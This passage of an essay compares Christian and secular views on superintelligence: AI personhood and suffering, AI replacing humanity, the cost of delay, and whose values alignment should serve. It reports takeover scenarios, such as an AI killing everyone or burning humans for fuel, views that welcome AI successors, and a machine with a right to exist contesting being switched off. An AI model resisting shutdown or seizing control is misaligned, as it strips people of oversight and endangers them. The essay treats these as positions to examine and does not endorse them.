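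In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it on the present course. They are at least as alarmed as Benanti, but they disagree with him about this. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They would regard it as a betrayal to make machines that could think, feel and dream, and then enslave them.

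Other secular researchers have endorsed a position closer to Benanti's. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute after a meeting in New Orleans that January, opposes legal personhood for AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among its endorsers, alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders, which Johnnie Moore heads. Signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a signature is weak evidence of a signer's view on any one clause.

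The second half of that clause says that AI systems should not be designed "such that they deserve personhood". Benanti considers this precaution unnecessary because he believes no design could give a machine a soul. A secular signer who thinks machines might become conscious could consider it the more important half. They can both sign the clause without noticing that they disagree.

Some believers disagree with Benanti. Soryu Forall reportedly thinks that AI systems are already suffering, and Marius Dorobantu thinks Christians should welcome any machine with an authentic self as a neighbour.

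If a model can suffer, a company would need a good reason to run thousands of copies of it through distressing tests, or to train it to deny having experiences. Governments would have to decide whether to forbid attempts to build conscious machines. The question also matters for safety. The declaration calls for off-switches on powerful AI systems, and a machine with a right to continued existence could have a legal claim against anyone who switched it off. Benanti's position avoids that problem, but it risks permitting cruelty on an enormous scale if he is wrong about what machines can feel.

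One reader who commented on his essay thought it unwise to torture something merely because you believe it has no soul. The law can already forbid such cruelty without granting personhood. In many countries a farm animal is property, but its owner still commits a crime by tormenting it. Catholic teaching also condemns needless cruelty to animals, though it does not attribute immortal souls to them. AI systems could remain legal objects, as Benanti wishes, and have similar protection. This would not satisfy someone who thought a machine deserved freedom, but it would remove much of the practical disagreement while nobody knows whether machines feel anything.

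The word "person" causes some confusion. Companies are legal persons, and nobody supposes they have souls, so a court that granted an AI system legal personhood would not have decided what kind of thing it was. The declaration's signers still have a practical reason to resist the label, since they also worry that companies will use AI to avoid liability.

### Worthy successors

Secular technologists disagree with one another about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humans at least as sharply as they disagree with Christians. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a New York Times account of an argument in which Elon Musk said that machines would destroy humanity and Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They also quote Richard Sutton, who imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asked whether it was so bad that "humans are not the final form of intelligent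 life in the universe".

The charity Christians for Impact condemns this attitude because no successor could bear God's image. Yudkowsky and Soares also condemn it, but because they think killing people is villainy and the successor would probably be worthless. They doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious, and they think even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds.

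Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every human for fuel, tears stars apart, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy an odd drive left over from its training. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so an engineer who values complexity should approve of them, but nobody is watching and the AI never felt anything.

A case without killing or worthless successors can test whether the Christian and secular objections really differ. In this case, everyone now alive freely decides to have no more children, lives a long and happy life, and leaves the world to machines that are conscious, kind and wiser than any human. On Stefan Riedener's reading of Aquinas, this would still be a grave wrong, because humanity has a duty to continue. A Christian who thinks machines cannot know God would add that nothing left on earth could know him. Sutton would presumably be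 content. Yudkowsky and Soares might be sorry, because they hope that humans or their descendants will live alongside strange new civilisations, but their reasons for opposing a takeover would not make this one a crime.

The disagreement already has some bearing on policy. People who object only to murder and bad successors want to postpone the attempt until people know how to do it well, while those who object to replacement itself never want it to happen. They may also differ over changing human beings. The declaration's preamble groups altering humanity with replacing it when it criticizes an "influential fringe" that advocates them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who long for humanity to transform itself, would separate the two.

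Leaders of AI companies argued over a milder proposal in late November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against such a handover, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it absurd to attribute the idea to him.

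A Christian who believes that God appointed people to govern the earth can object to handing power to AI even if nobody dies, and so can an atheist who values self-government. They would disagree only if a nation voted freely to give up power permanently, because the atheist might have to respect the vote.

### Future people and the cost of waiting

Longtermists fear extinction mainly because of all the people who would never be born. A believer who rules out extinction can still expect an alarming number of deaths among people now alive, such as the 138 million in the earlier example. Both have reason to act, but their difference matters in practice because they may disagree about how long to wait.

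Some people argue that delaying superintelligence would let people die of diseases it might have cured. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Someone who counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive, and counts each death equally, should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.3 billion). Someone who also counts the 100 million billion future people in Riedener's illustration should accept the delay for a reduction of six chances in ten billion.

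The gap between those thresholds is enormous, but it matters only if the risk falls between them. If rushing ahead would very probably kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, delay is better under either way of counting.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument about lost lives on those grounds. They argue that a superintelligence that kills everyone will kill the sick too, so the sick gain nothing from rushing to build it. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI tools can speed up that research. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Few Christians will find much comfort in that, and revival depends on technology that doesn't exist.

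Their best point concerns consent. As far as they know, nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure, or asked the families. A follower of Aquinas would go further and doubt that anyone may risk other people's lives for a benefit, whatever the odds. That person would consider the threshold of 0.7 percentage points the wrong way to think about the problem.

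Believers also disagree about future people. Fr Peter Wygnanski mourns the saints who might never be born, which puts him closer on this question to a secular longtermist than to Christians who share Riedener's doubts about counting future people. He would have reason to support a longer delay than they would.

### Whose values

The word "alignment" covers two problems: how to make a system pursue a chosen aim, and which aim to choose. The first requires the same engineering for people of any religion or none, so someone who says that AI should serve God's will can work on it with someone who says it should serve human preferences. They can postpone many of their arguments about alignment, but not indefinitely, because companies are already choosing values for their models.

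In his encyclical, Leo denies that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. Applied to alignment, this is an objection to letting a company choose an AI's values by itself, and it would hold even if the company had solved the engineering problem.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a similar position on authority. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. So he and the Pope seem to agree that engineers should not rule.

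They could still disagree about what to do when a majority is wrong. In a country whose voters have legalised assisted dying, a patient might ask a hospital's AI system to help prepare the request. If democratic decisions are the final standard, the system should help. Catholic teaching treats assisted dying as gravely wrong whatever the law allows, so a Catholic hospital would want a system that declined. Secular liberals can't consistently dismiss this as theocracy, because they also believe that majorities may not vote away certain rights, though they disagree with the church about which rights those are.

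The policy question is who may adjust a model's values, and how far. A country could require one set of values in every model, or let hospitals, schools and churches choose among several. Tim Hwang's proposal for a Vatican alignment laboratory makes more sense in a world with many models than in one where a single system advises everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "outright dystopian" to lock civilisation into the values of 21st-century humans for ever, and ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen morality thousands of years ago. A Christian might answer that the commandment against murder is thousands of years old and still right. If God has revealed some moral truths, a machine that preserved them would not obviously do harm.

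But Christians also teach that sinful people misread God's will and that faith has to be free, which are good reasons not to let a machine permanently enforce anyone's reading of God's will. The declaration's signers, religious and secular, oppose any AI development that would irreversibly limit humanity's choices. Forall seems the least troubled by permanence of the people discussed here, and reportedly wanted a superintelligence to turn the world into a monastery.

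### Allies after the danger has passed

These differences do little harm to the campaign against superintelligence while nobody knows how to build one safely. But under the October 2025 statement, the prohibition would end if scientists broadly agreed that they could control a superintelligence and the public clearly wanted one.

Yudkowsky and Soares would then want people to build superintelligence, if they shared the scientists' confidence. They think humanity should build it someday and would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Johnnie Moore has called creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous. Better engineering would address only the danger, so he would have to campaign for a new prohibition, and some of the strongest supporters of the old one would oppose him.

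People who agreed to build such an AI would soon disagree about what it was. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whom Hardin quotes, contrasts powerful tools with AI "designed to replace people", and Benanti insists that a machine must always be a tool. But Yudkowsky and Soares would not want a tightly controlled future. If the new minds could feel, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect people to treat them as more than property, and might see Benanti's legal object as a slave.

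This disagreement also affects what these allies should support today. Alignment research could eventually let scientists honestly say that superintelligence is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to want that research, as long as nobody uses it as an excuse to hurry. Someone who believes that building superintelligence is wrong in itself would lose the most persuasive argument against building it if the research succeeded. That person might prefer to spend the money on a permanent treaty, or on narrow tools that would make superintelligence seem unnecessary.
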